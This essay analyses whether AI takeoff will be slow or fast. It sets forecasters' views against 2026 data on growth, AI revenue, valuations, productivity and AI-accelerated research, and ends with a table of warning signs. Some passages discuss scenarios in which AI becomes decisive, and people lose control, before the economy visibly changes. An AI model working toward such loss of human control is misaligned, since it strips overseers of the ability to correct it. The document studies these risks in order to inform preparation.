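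Finally, a forecaster gains nothing from being right if nobody survives to score the question. In the invented split above, suppose half of the fast takeoffs kill everyone and no slow takeoff does. A forecaster who cares only about the score would ignore the fatal half, leaving 20 points for slow takeoff and 7.5 for fast, so the answer would rise from 57% to 73%. If slow takeoffs were equally likely to be fatal, this distortion would disappear. Habryka recognised the problem when he offered his bet. One remedy is for the bettor who expects survival to pay at the start and collect a larger sum later if the world survives, but this works only if the other bettor is likely to repay.

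### What decisions depend on

Someone deciding whether to wait for economic evidence needs to know how much is likely to come, and how early. In 2023, Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI capable of disempowering humanity would arrive before AI's economic impact, excluding its work on AI research, reached $3 trillion a year. He thought $3 trillion corresponded to only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks before it became that dangerous.

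That leaves an 85% chance of at least $3 trillion, which is only about 3% of world output. Spread over three years, it would add about one percentage point a year to growth, and people could easily disagree about the cause. A four-year doubling would add about $100 trillion. A forecaster can therefore consistently expect both some economic sign of powerful AI and a fast takeoff. A government can be somewhat hopeful if it plans to act on the first sign, but if it plans to wait for unmistakable growth, it is relying on takeoff being slow and on that growth coming before the danger.

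Other decisions depend on capability takeoff. Suppose a government starts work on a law once AI can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, and needs two years to bring it into force. On Davidson's 2023 figures, the law has between a 50% and 75% chance of taking effect before AI can do all cognitive tasks. Impact takeoff is more relevant to supporting workers who lose their jobs, and Davidson's central guess would allow about ten years for that.

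Decisions about security at AI companies have the earliest deadline. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method, and maybe the model itself. Christiano similarly worries that if a company builds a very powerful system and delays its release for safety, someone may steal it in the meantime. Both concerns apply whether output later doubles in one year or four.

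Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world* (2021) asks forecasters when, relative to the arrival of AGI, world output will first exceed every previous year's by 25%. In October 2025, the median answer from 65 forecasters was 3.4 years after AGI, with about a one in four chance that such growth would come at least 1.6 years before it. If they are right, a government that waited for 25% growth before preparing for AGI would probably begin after AGI had arrived.

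## Evidence that would tell the scenarios apart

World output is still growing at an ordinary pace, far below the 19% a year needed to double in four years. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025, according to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026).

The US economy has recently grown faster than the world economy. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that statisticians raised their estimate of growth between July and September from an annual rate of 3.4% to 4.3%. To double in four years, an economy has to grow by 4.4% every quarter, about as much as the US would grow in a whole year at its latest rate.

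Investment in AI accounts for part of US growth. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that, in the first estimate, spending on information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%, compared with 12.7% for all business investment. But consumers also spent more, and much of the AI equipment comes from abroad. The IMF expects US growth of only 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027.

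A war in the Middle East makes AI's effect on world growth even harder to see. The IMF's deputy research director, Petya Koeva Brooks, said that growth in 2026 would have fallen to 2.5% if countries and companies had not drawn down oil reserves, found other suppliers and cut demand. Those measures added 0.6 percentage points, probably more than AI has. Faster growth in 2027 would also be weak evidence of AI's influence, because the IMF expects the Middle East and Central Asia to rebound that year from a contraction.

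The IMF forecast is also weak evidence that AI will *not* raise growth. It assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

### Whether the years since 2018 count as evidence

People who follow the takeoff debate disagree about whether anything since 2018 bears on it. On one view, takeoff has already begun, in a form few people expected. AI systems that fall short of AGI can do things that most people once thought would require it, and they already make programmers and mathematicians more productive.

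The opposing view is that the debate was always about AI much more powerful than today's. World GDP has not yet doubled within four years, let alone one, and AI has had no clear effect on it, so people have had little chance to observe whether takeoff will be slow.

A third position is that ordinary GDP growth is evidence against Christiano's view if takeoff has begun or AGI is only a few years away. In his 2018 essay, he predicted that AI powerful enough to produce growth of perhaps 50% a year would probably arrive years before AI that could produce 100%. The most powerful AI would then arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed, and the world of 2026 has changed much less than that.

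The third position seems right, but only because of the condition attached to it. Christiano, Yudkowsky and most economists would all expect growth of around 3% while AI is a tiny part of the economy, so observing it gives no reason to favour any of them. It becomes informative when combined with a date for the first one-year doubling. If the IMF is right about 2026 and 2027, world output would have to grow at the following rates for a four-year doubling to finish in time:

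| Four-year doubling finishes at the end of | Growth needed in every year from 2028 |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 81% |
| 2029 | 37% |
| 2030 | 25% |
| 2031 | 19% |

Someone who expects a one-year doubling to begin in January 2030 must expect either a fast takeoff or growth of about 37% in both 2028 and 2029. The growth figures for 2026 don't matter to someone who expects the doubling to begin in 2045.

### What AI companies earn

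AI revenue is a more sensitive measure than GDP at this stage. In his reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano wrote that the biggest question was probably how much revenue AGI would earn before it became transformative. He considered a slow takeoff very likely if revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year before then. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, he thought the result would depend strongly on how people valued speculative investments in AGI.

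He guessed in early 2023 that this revenue was in the billions and growing two- to fourfold a year. The guess has held up well. If revenue had started at $2 billion and tripled every year, it would have reached about $120 billion by late 2026. At the end of October 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of about $131 billion.

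InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue run rate at $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $9 billion a year later. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports $71 billion at the end of September 2026 and $81 billion at the end of October. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) puts OpenAI's run rate at more than $40 billion in August, about double the figure at the end of 2025. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) puts it at $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

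Actual quarterly revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI provides a check. Anthropic's rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI's rose by nearly half to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

The next table converts these figures to annual growth and shows how the doubling test would classify takeoff in Christiano's additive model if all AI output grew at that rate indefinitely.

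| Combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic | Annual growth at that pace | 12/48-month version | 6/24-month version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate during 2025: about $7 billion to $29 billion | 4.1-fold | Fast | Slow, barely |
| Run rate from January to October 2026: $29 billion to $131 billion | 6.1-fold | Fast | Slow |
| Revenue from the second to the third quarter of 2026: $18 billion to $27 billion | 4.7-fold | Fast | Slow |
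| Run rate during October 2026: $121 billion to $131 billion | 2.6-fold | Slow | No six-month doubling |

The first three rows lie in the range, roughly fourfold to ninefold a year, where the two versions disagree.

If October's slower pace continued, takeoff would be slow in the 12/48-month version. But one month is too little to establish a trend, and Anthropic's run rate alone still grew at an annual rate of almost fivefold. The total slowed because OpenAI's run rate stopped growing. People familiar with the company blamed this largely on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. OpenAI had told investors to expect $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The size of that miss within weeks is a reason not to trust any extrapolation over several years.

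The choice of company also matters. OpenAI's quarterly revenue grew nearly threefold over the year to September 2026, which is close to the boundary. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times its revenue for the same period in 2025. If that pace continued indefinitely, it would mean a fast takeoff in both versions.

### Extending the trend

The combined run rate is about 0.12% of world output (roughly $110 trillion a year). Even if all of the increase since the end of 2025 counted as output, it would have added less than 0.1 percentage points to world growth. We would therefore expect ordinary GDP figures at this stage, whether takeoff turns out to be fast or slow.

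The effect would not stay small for long if revenue kept multiplying. The following table extends the October 2026 figure at threefold and fivefold growth, treating revenue as AI output. It holds all other output fixed, so the growth shown would be in addition to the usual 3%.

| Year to the end of October | Revenue at threefold growth | Added world growth | Revenue at fivefold growth | Added world growth |
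|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.4 trillion | 0.2% | $0.7 trillion | 0.5% |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 0.7% | $3.3 trillion | 2.4% |
| 2029 | $3.5 trillion | 2.1% | $16 trillion | 12% |
| 2030 | $11 trillion | 6.2% | $82 trillion | 52% |

The first one-year doubling of world output would begin around April 2030 at fivefold growth and near the end of 2032 at threefold growth. In the threefold case, added growth would be 18% and 45% in the two preceding years.

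The paths differ most in how much warning they give. On the slower path, with threefold growth, AI first adds about two percentage points to economic growth three years before the one-year doubling. On the faster path, with fivefold growth, this happens only about 18 months before the doubling, and world GDP figures for 2028 would not appear until the spring of 2029, leaving about a year. AI revenue would pass $1 trillion much earlier, around February 2028 on the faster path and September 2028 on the slower one, more than two years before the one-year doubling begins in both cases.

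AI revenue above $1 trillion would also test Yudkowsky's view, since he thought revenue in the trillions before the end of the world was close to ruled out. It would be much weaker evidence about Kokotajlo's view, which allows AI to be very profitable when people lose control. It would be consistent with most economists' views, because $1 trillion is less than 1% of world output.

If the revenue run rate grew fivefold a year, it would take another two years and eight months to reach even $10 trillion, the low end of Christiano's level of tens of trillions. At threefold growth, it would take nearly four years. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027, which Christiano now considers a real possibility, revenue would probably be well under $1 trillion. Under his rule, the classification would then depend on how people valued investments in AI.

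### What investors expect

Those valuations have risen greatly since early 2023, when Christiano guessed that investors valued AGI as a technology in the low hundreds of billions of dollars. By November 2026, Anthropic had ended its first day of trading worth about $1.3 trillion, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Even if the whole increase counted as output, it would come to only about half a percent of world output a year.

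These prices suggest that investors do not expect the fivefold path. If Anthropic's revenue grew fivefold a year for three years, it would reach about $10 trillion a year, nearly eight times the company's value on its first day. Investors might doubt that the growth will continue, or that Anthropic could keep much of the profit despite competition. They might also expect governments to take control of such a powerful company.

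Share prices are therefore a better signal of a profitable takeoff than of a fatal one, because someone who believed that a superintelligence would soon kill everyone would have little reason to pay more for Anthropic's shares. Prices are also unstable. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, and that some were considering $1.1 trillion a few weeks later, though the company's technology had not changed that much.

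### How long investment can keep rising

Part of AI's growth comes from investment, which can't outgrow the rest of the economy forever. Anthropic has promised to spend about $900 billion, mostly on computing, and expects about half of that to fall due before the end of 2030. OpenAI has committed around $750 billion for the rest of the decade. Together, the spending due by then averages about $280 billion a year, or a quarter of one percent of world output.

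So investment could physically double several more times, but it is less clear whether investors will pay for that. OpenAI recently reduced both the size of its latest funding round and its target valuation, and the IMF lists a reassessment of AI's profitability among the main risks to the world economy.

A fall in investment would make a fast takeoff less likely, but it wouldn't show that takeoff will be slow, because AI might never transform the economy. To tell a slow takeoff from no takeoff, one would need to know whether AI kept becoming more useful per dollar companies spent.

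### Why revenue is only a rough proxy

GDP counts the value a company adds to what it buys, not its total sales. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $376 million and spent 251% of that on computing, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026, computing costs were 48% of revenue. Revenue less computing costs went from about −$570 million to $6 billion over that period. Because the starting figure is negative, the company's growth on this crude measure can't be expressed as a meaningful multiple.

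The measure is crude because some of the computing is used to train new models, and national accounts may treat that training as investment. Much of the money also goes to chip makers and data centres that are themselves part of the AI sector. An estimate of AI output would have to include their value added, but count it only once.

Adding OpenAI's revenue to Anthropic's creates further problems. The companies have historically calculated revenue differently, and OpenAI's run rate combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from sales through the cloud businesses of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic spent 19% of its revenue on marketing and distribution, including those partnerships, up from 10% a year earlier.

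The use of AI can also grow faster than revenue. Meta and Microsoft were among Anthropic's largest customers, but they have been encouraging staff to use their own tools. If an engineer switches from Claude to one of those tools, Anthropic's revenue falls but the amount of AI work does not. Price cuts have a similar effect. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, rose tenfold in less than three months from early August, while OpenAI's total revenue run rate rose by only about a quarter between August and November.

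These problems affect estimates of the level of AI output more than the conclusion that it has been growing quickly. But they make it impossible to say with confidence whether the growth rate is 2.5-fold or fivefold, and the doubling test depends on that difference.

### Adoption and productivity

More businesses are buying AI, and those that already had it are buying much more. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had over 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 in the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. It reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. If that figure and the company's thirteenfold revenue growth cover comparable periods, about two thirds of its revenue came from customers it already had a year earlier.

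It is unclear how much this spending has produced. Early in 2026, some companies encouraged employees to use as much AI as possible. Businesses of all kinds have since begun to watch their AI spending more closely and limit how much AI their engineers can use. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 140% in the second quarter but by about 47% in the third.

Productivity, or output per hour worked, should reveal whether businesses are getting more done. The US figure rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, a publication of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) adds several details that help to interpret it:

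| US measure | Growth, or level |
|---|---|
| Productivity in the third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 3.6% |
| Productivity since late 2019, yearly average | 2.2% |
| Productivity from 2007 to 2019, yearly average | 1.5% |
| Manufacturing productivity in the third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 0.3% |
| Hours worked in the third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 0.1% |
| Workers' share of output in the third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% |

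Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle. But this period began three years before ChatGPT, and growth over the latest year was slightly below the period's average. Productivity grew much faster in the third quarter, but quarterly figures are volatile, and statisticians have just revised the second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1%.

Christiano expected AI to raise output first in manufacturing and the industries that supply it. That hasn't happened in the US. Manufacturing productivity hardly grew in the third quarter, although productivity in durable goods, which include machinery and electronics, rose at an annual rate of 2.2%. Current AI mostly does work on computers, so this is unsurprising. If AI could run factories and their productivity still did not rise, that would count against Christiano's forecast.

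The workers' share of output was the lowest since the series began in 1947. AI replacing people would lower this share, because money that once paid wages would go to the owners of machines and software, but high profits for other reasons would also lower it. Hours worked were nearly flat, and layoffs changed little in September, so there is no sign yet that AI is replacing workers on a large scale.

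Bottlenecks and an early takeoff could produce the same data, with businesses buying a great deal of AI while productivity improves modestly. The two should diverge in the next few years. If slow tasks limit the economy, each extra dollar spent on AI should add less to output than the last, and customers should eventually stop increasing their spending. If AI can do more and more of those tasks, spending and productivity should rise together.

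### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI accelerates its own development before it changes the rest of the economy, revenue and productivity will give too little warning, and the most important evidence will come from inside AI companies.

Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. This doesn't show that research is close to full automation, because writing code is only part of research and the slower parts can still limit the overall pace. Counting contributions also gives the same weight to a routine correction and an important new idea.

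Anthropic's workforce grew by about 170% in a year, to roughly 5,300, which suggests that people are still useful. A company close to replacing its researchers would have less reason to hire so many, although it might want more sales staff or people to supervise AI. The hiring does not rule out the AI Futures Project's first milestone, because a company could value its coding AI more than all its human engineers and still benefit from employing more of them. But it does indicate that people and AI complement each other, which makes a slow takeoff more likely in Christiano's model.

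METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. This estimate is more relevant than the share of code because it concerns the speed of progress. But Anthropic also spent more than four times as much on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same period of 2025. Some of the faster progress would therefore have happened without help from AI, and separating the effect of AI from that of higher spending requires judgement.

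A single doubling of research speed would not settle whether takeoff is fast or slow. In Davidson's simple calculation, which leaves out AI's help with research, capability takeoff takes eight years. If progress were permanently twice as fast, it would take four. That might still be long enough for a four-year doubling of output, if businesses adopted AI quickly from the start.

If research speed doubled several times in quick succession while world growth stayed near 3%, that would be much stronger evidence of a fast takeoff than a single doubling, because world output would have almost no time to double over four years before it first doubled in one. If research stayed at about twice its old speed for several years, a shortage of chips, data or human judgement would be a likely explanation, and a fast takeoff would look less plausible.

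Research and revenue are best judged together, because both need computing power. A company that thought it was close to superintelligence might shift computers from paying customers to research. Its revenue would stop growing just as its AI began to improve faster. An observer who watched only revenue would think that takeoff had become slower or less likely, when the opposite was true. Kokotajlo worries about this kind of case, in which AI becomes decisive without first spreading through the economy.

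### Signs to watch

A useful sign has to appear, and be visible, while people can still affect the outcome. AI revenue does well on both counts. Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, so it must now publish its accounts every quarter. OpenAI does not expect to list its shares before 2027, and many of its figures still come from unnamed sources. Research speed could give an even earlier warning, but outsiders can measure it only if companies provide the data.

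The table lists eight signs. The second column gives Christiano's expectations, the third gives Yudkowsky's and Kokotajlo's, and the fourth gives those of economists who think bottlenecks will prevent a one-year doubling. The thresholds are rough, and some signs fit more than one expectation.

| Sign | Growth speeds up in steps | AI becomes decisive before GDP moves | Output never doubles in a year | Early enough to act on? |
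|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue passes $1 trillion a year | Yes, and reaches tens of trillions before superintelligence | Yudkowsky: almost certainly not. Kokotajlo: possibly | Possibly, but it later levels off | Yes |
| Research speed at AI companies doubles several times | Yes, while the wider economy also accelerates | Yes, while the wider economy barely changes | No, because people, chips or data become scarce | Yes, if companies publish the data |
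| Developers stop selling their best AI and use it themselves | Rarely, because selling each generation is profitable | Quite likely | No clear prediction | Yes, but companies may hide it |
| US productivity growth stays above 4% a year | Yes, years before superintelligence | No | Possibly, for a limited time | Yes |
| Factories produce far more with few extra workers | Yes, among the first large effects | No | Only gradually, because physical work is hard to automate | Yes |
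| People become unnecessary for nearly all tasks | Yes, gradually and across many industries | Perhaps only after they have lost control | No, or only over many decades | Yes, if it happens gradually |
| World growth stays above 5% without a recession to recover from | Yes, for several years | Not before people lose control | Possibly, but it then settles | Only if takeoff is slow |
| World output doubles in four years | Yes, before it doubles in one | Not before people lose control | Possibly, with no one-year doubling afterwards | Probably too late for most preparation |
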